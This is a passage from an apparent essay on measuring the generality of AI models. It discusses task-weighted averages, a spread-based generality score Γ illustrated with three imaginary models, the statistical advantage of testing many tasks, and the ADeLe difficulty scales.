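E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's performance on task t. This avoids any claim about what is inside the model, but someone still has to choose Q. If each task is one of Legg and Hutter's environments and its chance of being drawn is proportional to 2^(−K), the average ranks agents exactly as their measure of intelligence does. Changing the name therefore doesn't settle which tasks should count.

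Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide where a model fails, so they also look at how its success rate ψ(h) changes with difficulty h. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo, they calculate the spread S of the model's successes around their average difficulty h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

They measure generality directly as Γ = 1/S, where S is the spread. A model that succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails every harder one has a smaller spread, and so a higher Γ, than a model whose successes are scattered. The table applies the formula to three imaginary models.

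| Model | Tasks it can do | Γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | All tasks up to difficulty 2 and none beyond | 1.22 |
| B | Half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 4 | 0.61 |
| C | All tasks up to difficulty 4 and none beyond | 0.43 |

Γ gives a sensible result when comparing A with B. Their successes add up to the same total, but A's limit is much easier to predict. But C can do everything that A and B can do and still gets the lowest score, because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. By itself, Γ is therefore useful only for comparing models with the same overall ability.

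The case for testing many kinds of task is stronger. Suppose a model's true success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an evaluator tests one task, the result will typically be about 20 points from the model's overall average, even after a million questions. With 25 tasks chosen at random, the typical error falls to about 4 points. In Dhar and colleagues' final formula, the error shrinks with the total number of questions. The formula omits these differences between tasks and so understates the advantage of breadth.

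A good estimate of the average doesn't show which tasks a model can do. To find that out, an evaluator needs the curve ψ(h), which shows where success drops, and a way to rate the difficulty of tasks nobody has tried. ADeLe is meant to provide both, using 18 kinds of difficulty instead of one.
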